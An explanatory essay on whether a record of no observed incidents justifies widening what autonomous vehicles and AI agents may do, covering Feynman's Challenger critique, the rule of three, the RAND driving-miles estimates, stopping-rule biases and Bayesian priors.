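# Absence of observed incidents as a reason to widen what autonomous systems may do

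## The argument from a quiet record to wider authority

Companies, regulators and ordinary users often widen what an automated system may do because nothing has gone wrong with it so far. For example, the operator of a driverless taxi service may ask the regulator to allow its cars onto motorways after eight months on city streets without a serious crash. A retailer whose staff approve refunds drafted by a software agent may drop the approval step after six weeks without a complaint. Both decisions seem reasonable, and banks mostly succeed with a similar approach when they raise the credit limits of customers who have always paid. But inferring from a clean record that a system can be given more authority depends on several claims that people rarely state, and any of them can be false while the record stays clean.

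### Incidents, exposure and scope

An *incident* is an event of a kind named in advance as harmful, such as a crash with injury, a refund paid to a fraudster or the deletion of data nobody asked to delete. *Exposure* is the amount of operation in which an incident could have occurred, counted in miles, hours, tasks or runs. A *run* is one unit of exposure that either contains an incident or does not. For the refund agent, a run might be a single refund request. The *incident rate* is the probability of an incident per unit of exposure. A *quiet period* is a stretch of operation in which nobody observed an incident, though one may have occurred.

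The definition of an incident includes the words "in advance" because a record can become quiet when people change what they count. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes a case from the shuttle's main engines. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Tests of the shuttle engines found many cracked blades, and defenders of the engine's certification answered that only a completely fractured blade should count. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He allowed that they might be right, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he objected that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it.

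The same choice arises with driverless cars. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the state had barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The company said that its recent encounters there had involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes alone would not have included them.

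*Scope* is what a system may do and where. For a vehicle it covers roads, hours, weather and speeds, and engineers call it the *operational design domain*. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses the engineering association SAE's definition. The domain is the set of operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the driving system, including geography, time of day, the physical environment and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. The taxi operator that wants to use motorways is therefore asking to widen its domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, covers a draft UN regulation under which a manufacturer must describe the domain down to speed limits, lighting and the other road users that the vehicle will meet. The UN's vehicle-standards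 forum has since approved the first global rules of this kind, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

An *AI agent* is a language-model system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, and distinguishes them from simple chatbots, which do not control the steps of a workflow. An agent's scope consists of its tools, data, permissions and supervision, the last of which is easy to overlook. When the retailer removes the human reviewer, the agent keeps the same model, instructions and refund tool, but its scope grows considerably because it can now issue refunds that it could previously only propose.

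A *pilot* is a limited deployment that people run to inform a decision about a wider one. People often call a quiet period a pilot only after it has ended. The difference matters because the designers of a real pilot can choose beforehand what to count, how to look for it and how long to run it.

### The five premises

Feynman found that NASA officials used the argument from a quiet record in Flight Readiness Reviews, the meetings where they decided whether a shuttle could fly. They often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had taken it and survived. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were safe. Feynman replied that the designers never meant the rings to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning. He compared the officials' reasoning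 to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He also noticed that the reviews became slightly less strict each time, as a risk accepted in one review became the baseline for the next.

A much milder version appears in OpenAI's guide, which recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Its examples include cancelling orders, making payments and authorising large refunds. This is sensible advice, and the guide pairs it with other safeguards, such as a risk rating for every tool. But it doesn't specify what should increase that confidence, and a few weeks without incident are the easiest evidence to obtain.

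Set out in full, the argument concludes that the system may take on the wider scope, and it rests on five premises:

1. The record was long enough. A system with an unacceptable incident rate would probably have had an incident within that much exposure.
2. Incidents would have been seen. Had one occurred, somebody would have recognised it and entered it in the record.
3. The runs were separate evidence about one unchanging system. They did not all repeat the same easy case, and the system that produced the record is the system that will now do more.
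4. The new scope resembles the old one in whatever respects cause incidents.
5. The risk still open is tolerable at the new scale. No finite record brings the possible incident rate down to zero, so some risk always remains.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The taxi operator may have driven many miles with good sensors and still know little about merging at motorway speed. The retailer may have a representative sample of refund requests but no way to detect refunds paid in error, because customers who receive money they were not owed do not complain. If the agent's supplier replaced the underlying model in week five, most of the six-week record comes from a different system.

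The shuttle engines show that even a seemingly small change can make a new scope unlike the old one. NASA had been flying them at 104% of their rated power and planned to go to 109% for heavier payloads. Feynman reported that, judging from some data on the material, cracks would appear in about half the time at the higher level. Engineers therefore halved the running time at 104% before counting it towards the new level. The adjustment was reasonable, and more than most people do when they carry a record over, but nobody had studied how uncertain the conversion was.

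Under the argument from a quiet record, it is also up to others to object when a premise lacks support. If nobody does, the absence of incidents counts in favour of expansion. By contrast, under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, developers who cannot demonstrate enough assurance of safety within the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further. On that approach, a record too short to show anything is a reason to keep the system's authority as it is or reduce it, even if the record contains no incidents.

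### When silence is evidence

A quiet record can have some value as evidence. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", taken literally, would make every such record worthless, and logic textbooks list the "argument from ignorance" among the fallacies. But Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some versions of the argument are legitimate when treated as a matter of probability, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Assessing a quiet record therefore requires a way to tell a weak case from a strong one.

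The way to do it is to compare two chances: the chance of a quiet record if the system is safe, and the chance of the same record if it is not. If the two are nearly equal, the silence says almost nothing about which kind of system this is. If a quiet record would be likely from a safe system and surprising from an unsafe one, it counts for a lot. Bayes' theorem turns the comparison into a rule for changing one's mind:

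odds of safe to unsafe after the record = odds before the record × (chance of quiet if safe ÷ chance of quiet if unsafe)

Suppose an assessor is initially 50% confident that a system is safe, and assume for simplicity that a safe system never has an incident. Let *d* be the probability that an unsafe system has an incident during the pilot. An unsafe system then has no incidents with probability 1 − *d*, so after a pilot with no incidents, the assessor's confidence that the system is safe is 1 ÷ (2 − *d*).

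With *d* at 10%, that is 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%. The assessor has learned almost nothing from the perfect pilot, because an unsafe system would have produced the same result nine times out of ten. With *d* at 95%, the figure is 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%, even though the two pilots might look identical in a slide deck.

Exposure is one of the things that separate them. Suppose an "unsafe" refund agent pays out wrongly on one request in a thousand, and the retailer notices every wrong payment. If requests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment in *n* requests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance reaches 10% after about 105 requests and 95% after about 3,000. This is an instance of the statisticians' rule of three, which says that after *n* independent runs without an incident, incident rates up to about 3/*n* remain plausible. A retailer handling 20 requests a day would collect 840 in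 its six weeks. An unsafe agent would have about a 57% chance of paying out wrongly at least once in that time, so six quiet weeks raise the assessor's confidence that the agent is safe from 50% to about 70%. This is real evidence, though probably less than the retailer took it to be, and reaching 95% would take about five months.

The value of *d* also depends on the premises about detection and separate runs. An incident that nobody would have noticed lowers *d* as much as one that never had time to occur, and a thousand near-copies of one request may test the system little more than one request would.

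A post on Econlib quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on why the absence of a sign must count as evidence. If seeing a sign would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to see it must lower that probability, because the starting probability is the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is. In the weak pilot, a safe system is certain to be quiet and an unsafe one is 90% likely to be. An assessor who thinks the two are equally likely should therefore expect a quiet pilot with 95% probability. A quiet pilot raises confidence in safety only from 50% to 52.6%, because it was likely whether or not the system was safe. An incident, which has a 5% probability, lowers confidence to zero, since a safe system is assumed never to have one. The weighted average of the two results is still 50%.

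The same arithmetic applies to the shuttle. Feynman reported that estimates of the probability of losing a vehicle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. The probability of that record was about 79% if the engineers' estimate was right and very nearly 100% if the managers' was. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should therefore have given the managers' estimate a probability of about 56% after those 24 flights. The loss on the next flight was a thousand times more probable under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'.

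Even the 56% is too favorable to the managers, because it is based only on the fact that every vehicle came back. The record also contained eroded seals, which are more probable in a joint that is close to failing than in one that works as its designers intended, so an honest assessment has to include them. A record with no instances of the named incident can still contain many of its precursors.

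The calculation ignores that safety is a matter of degree and that acceptable systems sometimes have incidents. Its starting probability of 50% is also a convenience. An assessor who started at 10% would reach only about 69% after the stronger pilot, so what people knew beforehand can matter as much as the record.

The calculation also has no bearing on the last two premises, because it covers only the old scope. Suppose the retailer is satisfied that the agent wrongly pays out on at most one request in a thousand. At 20 requests a day and a cap of $50, that means an average of at most one bad refund every 50 days, costing up to $50. If the retailer then extends the agent to all its shops, with 5,000 requests a day and a cap of $1,000, the same rate would mean an average of up to five bad refunds a day and losses of up to $5,000. The business may be able to bear that, but the record can't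 be used to decide whether it can. The rate may well rise too, since a $1,000 refund is more likely to attract fraudsters than a $50 one.

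## The rule of three and the exposure needed to bound a rare harm

The first premise of the argument from a quiet record is that the record was long enough. The length needed depends on how low an incident rate someone wants to establish. From an existing record, an operator can calculate the *upper bound*, the highest incident rate that the record does not rule out at a stated level of confidence. An operator planning a pilot can reverse the calculation to find how many quiet runs would rule out an unacceptable rate.

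Doctors faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. Statisticians call it a zero-numerator problem because the observed rate is a fraction with zero on top. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces the rule of three to a 1981 article by Louis and to *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in an American medical journal. The 1983 article's examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. Medical Algorithms' *Rule of thumb by Rumke for the upper confidence limits* credits the same rule to Rumke, so several people may well have found it independently.

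Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons claimed that their patients had no deaths or even no complications. The Cologne team examined well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the rate of that injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. By the rule of three, those bounds correspond to series of about 750 and 25 operations. Twenty-five operations without such an injury could not rule out a rate of 12 in 100, though nobody believed the true rate was that high. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare the technique the method of choice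 based on a single series.

### Deriving the bound

Let *p* be the incident rate per run, and assume that the runs are independent and that *p* stays the same throughout. One run passes quietly with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all pass quietly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a quiet record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a quiet record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

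(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives the exact answer, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The approximate answer comes from taking natural logarithms instead:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 2.996. Rounding to 3 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 30 runs without an incident, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule of three gives 10%. After 20 runs, the

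 figures are 14% and 15%, and after 1,000 they differ by less than one part in 300. The rule always slightly overstates the bound, because −ln(1 − *p*) is a little larger than *p*. A more accurate formula that can still be worked out by hand is 3/(*n* + 1.7), which Browne found by trial and error in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. It stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more runs.

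Miles and hours do not come in separate runs, so for them it is more natural to start from the Poisson distribution. This gives the probability of each possible number of events when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If a system should have *m* incidents on average over the whole record, the probability that it has none is e^(−*m*). (Cutting the record into *n* thin slices, each with an incident probability of *m*/*n*, gives (1 − *m*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*m*) as the slices get thinner.) Setting this equal to 5% gives

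e^(−*m*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln 20 = 2.996

In the Poisson version, the upper bound on the expected number of incidents is about 3, and dividing it by the exposure, in miles or hours, again gives the bound on the rate. The 3 is the number of incidents that a system exactly at the bound would have had on average. A record with no incidents therefore rules out a given rate only once a system with that rate would be expected to have had about three.

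Other confidence levels need a different multiplier, equal to −ln(1 − confidence):

| Confidence | Multiplier | Upper bound after 3,000 quiet runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1 in 650 |
| 99.5% | 5.30 | 1 in 570 |

The record is the same in every row, so a bound is incomplete without its confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the same record gives an upper bound less than a quarter of the one at 95%.

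Two analysts who both report a 95% bound may get different numbers. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, finds the rate at which the chance of seeing no events is 2.5%, which gives an upper bound of about 3.7/*n*, or 12% after 30 runs. Statistical software often does the same. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program Prism uses 2.5% for consistency with its intervals for data that include events, which leave another 2.5% at the lower end. With no events, the lower limit is zero, so the result is a 97.5% upper bound. Users who want a 95% bound have to request a 90% interval.

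The method also works after an incident. The probability of at most one incident is e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, so the upper bound after one incident in *n* runs is about 4.74/*n*. After two it is about 6.30/*n*. An agent with one incident in 3,000 runs therefore has a bound of about 1 in 630, where a clean record would have given 1 in 1,000, and it can get back to 1 in 1,000 by completing about 1,750 more runs without another incident. Most managers would treat those two records very differently, yet the bounds differ by only 58%. (The nature of the incident may of course matter much more than the count.)

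### What "95% confidence" means

The bound is derived by assuming an incident rate and calculating how likely the observed record would be at that rate. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore doesn't mean that, given the record, there is a 95% probability that this agent's incident rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The 95% describes how often the method works. Kalra and Paddock explain that before the data come in, the bound is a random quantity with a 95% chance of covering the true rate, and that afterwards it is a fixed number that either covers it or does not. Strictly, the chance is *at least* 95%, since Scholz (2007) and other statisticians define an exact bound by its lowest probability of covering the true rate over all possible rates.

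A method for calculating 95% upper bounds can work as intended across a group of agents and still give a bound that is too low for every agent with no incidents. Suppose 200 agents each complete 3,000 runs, and each has a true incident rate of 1 in 900. About seven will finish without an incident, and their upper bound of 1 in 1,000 will be below the true rate. The other 193 will have at least one incident, so their bounds will be 1 in 630 or higher. More than 96% of the bounds therefore cover the true rate, but a buyer who hears only about the seven agents with perfect records will be misled every time. Calculating the probability that a particular agent with no incidents is safe requires a prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns to the possible incident rates before seeing the record.

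The upper bound isn't an estimate of the incident rate either. As Eypasch and colleagues point out, a small series has a higher bound than a large one because less is known about the operation, not because the operation is more dangerous.

Short records without incidents are particularly weak evidence because an unsafe system will often produce them. The unsafe refund agent, which makes one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, would handle 500 requests without a wrong payment 61% of the time, and 1,000 requests 37% of the time. Bland applies the corresponding calculation to planning a study. To have a 90% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100 cases, one needs 229 cases, because 0.99²²⁹ is about 0.1. For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, one needs about 2,300.

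### Choosing when to start and stop counting

All of this assumes that nobody picked the record by looking at the results. Suppose a team resets its counter to zero after every incident and makes an announcement when the counter reaches 3,000. An agent with an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 is certain to get there eventually, after an average of about 19,100 runs and 19 incidents. "No incidents in the last 3,000 runs" will then be true, but it will no longer justify 95% confidence, because any agent that can complete a run without an incident would produce the same announcement if the team waited long enough. The full record of 19 incidents in 19,100 runs gives approximately the correct rate.

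The trouble comes from choosing both the start and the end of the count. *Another rule of three, this one in statistics*, from Decision Science News, simulates a case where only the end is open to choice. Inspectors tested products from a production line until they found a defect, then calculated 3/*n* from the number of good products before it. Stopping there gives the longest possible defect-free count, yet across 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, the bound was above the true rate about 95% of the time. When the inspectors stopped halfway to the first defect, the bound was above the true rate about 99.8% of the time.

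This happens because 3/*n* can fall below the true rate *p* only if *n* is greater than 3/*p*. If the count began with the first product, that requires more than 3/*p* good products in a row from the start, which has a probability of about 5% no matter when the inspectors decide to stop. Stopping early does ruin the observed rate. Every production line has an observed defect rate of zero until its first defect, so only the length of a defect-free period is informative.

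Stopping when the record looks good is more damaging if the team would have carried on after a bad result. For instance, a team may plan 3,000 runs to establish a bound of 1 in 1,000, then decide after a single incident to continue to 4,744, where one incident gives the same bound. Even if the team counts every run and incident, an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass. It has a 5% chance of having no incidents in the first 3,000 runs, and a further 2.6% chance of having exactly one in those runs and none in the next 1,744. The risk of wrongly passing it is 7.6%, and each further extension adds to that.

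A team that has repaired the fault has a better reason to start again, because the earlier runs belong to a different system. But repairs sometimes fail, and every restart is another chance for a faulty agent to pass by luck. If an agent has an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 and ten repairs in a row change nothing, it has about a 40% chance of getting through at least one of ten 3,000-run pilots, one after each repair, without an incident. A company that tries ten equally bad agents and keeps the one with the clean record runs the same risk. In both cases, teams can protect against this by setting the starting point and length of the pilot beforehand and reporting the failed attempts along with the successful one.

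### Miles of driving

The best-known application of this arithmetic to automated vehicles is the RAND study. Kalra and Paddock compared fully autonomous cars with American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles. To turn miles into time, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. They asked how far such cars would have to go to support three different claims:

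| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their rate is no higher than the human rate, assuming none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Their rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

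The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, by dividing 2.996 by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The imagined fleet would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock present this as a minimum, since real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes.

Good cars would also often fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers should have about three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of having none. That chance would be 22% for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. A regulator who required no deaths over that distance would therefore reject many cars that would have saved lives. The study's other two calculations avoid this problem by allowing for deaths and counting them.

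Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. A count of *x* independent events typically varies by about √*x*, so its 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the count, is 1.96/√*x*, which equals 20% when *x* is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the imagined fleet. Safer cars would need longer because deaths would be rarer.

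Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people takes even longer. The distance required depends on the study's *power*, the probability that it detects a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock first give a figure of about 5 billion miles, but at that distance the power is only 50%, so half of such studies would fail to confirm a real improvement. Raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

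Injury and crash rates take less driving to bound because injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths. The imagined fleet could drive 1.6 million miles in a month, but it would have to be much safer than human drivers to do so without a reported crash. It would need about three years to show a 20% improvement in the crash rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries, and that only crash rates could plausibly be compared this way.

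By comparison, Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with 11 crashes, two of them involving injuries, and no deaths. The rule of three puts the upper bound on their death rate at about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Robotaxi fleets have since driven much farther.

These distances apply to cars that can drive on any road, so a service that keeps to slow city streets needs a benchmark from those streets. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although many crashes go unreported and the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Allowing for this would make the distances longer. A regulator might instead accept evidence that the cars are at worst slightly more dangerous than people, and Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that this could take fewer miles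 if the cars are actually safer.

The gap between the table's columns may also lead people to use the crash record in place of the missing evidence about deaths. This may be reasonable if the same faults cause both, but anyone who does it has to show that they do. A car that avoids most minor bumps but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at speed would do well on crashes and badly on deaths.

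### Runs of an agent

The same calculations apply to an AI agent. Suppose an operator wants to show that its agent deletes data without being asked in at most one of every 10,000 runs. This takes 30,000 runs with no such deletion, or 150 days at 200 runs a day. If one such deletion occurs, it takes about 47,400 runs in total, or 237 days.

Estimating a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% would require about 96 incidents, and therefore about 960,000 runs. At 200 runs a day, that would take 13 years. If human staff make this mistake once in 10,000 tasks and the agent's true rate is 20% lower, a study with 80% power would need about 1.2 million runs to detect the difference, which would take 17 years. An operator will almost certainly have replaced the model long before then.

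Agents can build up exposure faster than cars, and a service handling 20,000 tasks a day would complete 30,000 runs in 36 hours. But a busier agent can also cause harm more often, so a higher workload doesn't lower the bound on incidents per day. After *T* days without an incident at a steady workload, the upper bound is three incidents per *T* days, however many runs the agent completed each day. Six weeks without an incident therefore leave open the possibility of one every two weeks. This is true at both 200 and 20,000 tasks a day, although the bound per run is 1 in 2,800 at the lower workload and 1 in 280,000 at the higher.

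Whether one incident every two weeks is acceptable depends on the kind of incident. Six weeks without one may be enough evidence for clumsy emails to customers, but it is far too short for the loss of a customer database. The quiet period gives the same bound for both, so a single figure for "incidents" can hide that the record is adequate for mild incidents and nearly useless for severe ones. If an operator could tolerate an error once in 100 runs, 300 runs without one are enough to bound it at that rate, which takes a day and a half at 200 tasks a day.

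### Is the rule too pessimistic?

Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, argue that the rule of three serves decision-makers badly because it gives them a worst case, when people usually want to know the most likely risk. They also argue that it leads to incoherent comparisons. If an established treatment has caused complications in 2 of 500 patients, a hospital will record its risk as 2/500. If a new treatment has caused none in 125, the hospital will use 3/125. It is then comparing a best guess about the old treatment with a worst case for the new one, so the new one will nearly always look worse.

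Quigley and colleagues propose estimating the risk as 2/(5*n*) when no incident has occurred in *n* trials, and as the ordinary proportion *x*/*n* when there have been *x* incidents. The formula approximates a method from Quigley and Revie (2011), *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, that chooses the estimate to minimize the largest expected error. In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications among an estimated 500 feeding tubes, a risk of 0.4%, and then began to have a consultant check an X-ray before each tube was used. The next 125 tubes caused no known complications. For those tubes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, and the new formula gives an estimate of 0.32%. Quigley and colleagues take the 0.32% estimate as a sign that the X-ray check reduced the risk.

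Part of the complaint is correct. Nobody should compare an upper bound with an observed proportion, and Quigley and colleagues are right that the pessimism accumulates when people combine several bounds. Suppose an agent uses ten tools in every task and completes 1,000 tasks without an incident. Each tool then has an upper bound of 0.3%. Adding the ten bounds gives 3% per task, although the same 1,000 tasks establish a bound of 0.3% for all ten tools at once.

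Winkler and colleagues had earlier described a case in which the rule of three gave a less cautious answer than intended. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. Because the disorder was so rare, using that bound put the probability that she had it below 2%. A higher false-positive rate makes a positive result less worrying, so assuming the worst about the test gave her parents the most reassuring estimate. Using the observed rate of zero would have made the disorder certain. Their own analysis, which included a prior, gave a probability of 5.3%.

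The proposed replacement does much worse as evidence of an improvement. If the X-ray check had made no difference and the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the chance of 125 tubes without a complication would still have been 0.996¹²⁵, or 61%. So the formula would usually have indicated an improvement even if there had been none. In general, 2/(5*n*) falls below an old rate once the new system has completed enough runs that 0.4 incidents would be expected at that rate. A system whose rate hasn't changed gets that far without an incident 67% of the time, so 2/(5*n*) is an upper bound with about 33% confidence.

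The formula can also mislead in the other direction. Winkler and colleagues discuss a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, that was known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent had caused none in 167 patients. The proposed formula puts the new agent's risk at 0.24%, so it looks more dangerous than the old one. If there were still no serious reactions, the new agent would start to look safer at the 267th patient, purely because the number of patients had passed a threshold.

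A better way to make the feeding-tube comparison coherent is to consider both periods together. Two complications occurred among 625 tubes, both in the first 500. If the risk never changed, the chance of that is about 64%, so the absence of complications in the last 125 is no surprise. The old risk is very uncertain. By the table in *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, two complications in 500 are compatible with a risk anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The hospital may also have overestimated the risk, because it looked back over those six months after a serious incident had occurred in them. Choosing a period because it contains an incident makes the old system look worse, and starting the new period after the last incident biases the comparison further in the new system's favor.

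The 2/(5*n*) formula may still be useful for putting a single figure on a risk, for instance to rank a long list of hazards. But the hospital wanted to know whether the X-ray check was worth a consultant's time. Even if it took the old risk of 0.4% as exact, it would need about 750 tubes in a row without a complication to show with 95% confidence that the risk had fallen. At the pace of those two months, that would take a year.

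## What earlier knowledge adds to a failure-free record

The hospital had good reason to expect its X-ray check to help, since a consultant can see on an X-ray where a tube has gone. The calculation that gave 750 incident-free tubes leaves this knowledge out, so it would give the same number for a check that nobody had reason to trust. With Bayesian methods, an assessor can express such knowledge as a prior, then use Bayes' theorem to update it with the record, which gives the *posterior*. But somebody has to choose the prior, and the choice matters most when the record contains no incidents.

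### Priors meant to express ignorance

For an incident rate *p* per run, statisticians usually use a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which weights each rate in proportion to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The probability of *n* runs without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so multiplying the two gives a Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*) posterior. Winkler and colleagues explain that such a prior is equivalent to having seen *a* incidents in *a* + *b* earlier runs. The probability of an incident on the next run is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

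The *uniform prior*, with *a* = *b* = 1, treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* quiet runs, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next run is also quiet. This is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Laplace applied to the sunrise. *The sun always rises?* (2009) quotes his calculation. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. According to Gleeson, Laplace added that this was unreasonably low for anyone who understood why the sun rises. The formula uses only the number of mornings and does not include any knowledge of astronomy.

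Under the uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* failure-free runs is about 3/(*n* + 1), which is nearly the same as the 3/*n* given by the rule of three. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule. An operator who reads 3/*n* as a probability statement about its own system is therefore assuming something like a uniform prior, probably without knowing it.

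The *Jeffreys prior*, with *a* = *b* = ½, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% than the uniform prior does. It is named after Harold Jeffreys. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) explains that his book set out a general principle for deriving such priors from the probability model for the data. The 95% bound under this prior is about 1.92/*n* after *n* quiet runs. After 1,000 quiet runs, the bound is about 1 in 520, compared with about 1 in 330 under the uniform prior. The probability of an incident on the next run is then 1 in 2,002 under the Jeffreys prior and 1 in 1,002 under the uniform prior.

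The two priors disagree because the posterior after *x* incidents depends on *a* + *x*. When *x* is zero, that sum is just *a*, so halving *a* roughly halves the estimated rate. After ten incidents, the sum is 11 under the uniform prior and 10.5 under the Jeffreys prior, so the choice hardly matters. The uniform prior's 95% bound is 56% higher than the Jeffreys bound with no incidents, 21% higher after one and 4% higher after ten. Winkler and colleagues also tried letting *a* and *b* shrink towards zero together. For the 167 patients who had no serious reaction to a new contrast agent, this lowered the bound from 1.8% to almost zero.

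All these priors are symmetrical, so they place half their probability on incident rates above 50%. Nobody would deploy a refund agent they thought had an even chance of getting most refunds wrong. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on what people already know. They took the old contrast agent's rate of 0.15% as the expected rate for the new one and assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. A beta prior fitted to those two judgements has *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96. After the 167 patients without an incident, the expected rate falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper bound to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

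This prior is more realistic for high rates but very strange for low ones. It implies a 50% probability that the new agent harms fewer than one patient in about 700 million. Neither of the two judgements supports anything close to that figure, which arises only because a beta curve that fits both must have this shape. The shape also explains why 167 patients could cut the expected rate to a seventh of its starting value, even though an agent exactly as risky as the old one would have had a 78% chance of producing the same failure-free record.

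### Predicting the next stretch

An operator who is about to expand a system's use wants to know how likely the next stretch is to be quiet as well. Under the uniform prior, each further quiet run slightly raises the probability of another, and the probability of *m* more in a row is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 runs without an incident, the chance that the next 9,000 will also be free of incidents is 1,001/10,001, or 10%, under a uniform prior. (The Jeffreys prior gives 32%.) So an operator who knows nothing else about the agent should expect a 90% chance of at least one incident before the agent has done ten times as much work as in the pilot.

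Tuyl and colleagues point out that the 3 in the rule of three is a limit on the average number of incidents in the next *n* runs, after *n* runs without one. The actual number can be higher by chance, though people sometimes read the rule as a limit on that number too. Under the uniform prior, the next *n* runs have a 1/2 chance of no incidents, a 1/4 chance of one, a 1/8 chance of two, and so on. The probability of three or fewer is 93.75%, just short of 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for predictions.

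The even chance of another quiet period as long as the last was already familiar to software engineers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what anyone could conclude about an aircraft's or a power station's software from a test without failures. They measured exposure in hours and used a gamma prior, the counterpart of the beta for a rate per hour. It has the same two parameters, which one can think of as *a* incidents in *b* earlier hours. After *t*₀ quiet hours, *b* becomes *b* + *t*₀. Averaging the chance of *t* more quiet hours over all the rates in the posterior then gives

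chance of *t* more quiet hours = ((*b* + *t*₀) ÷ (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

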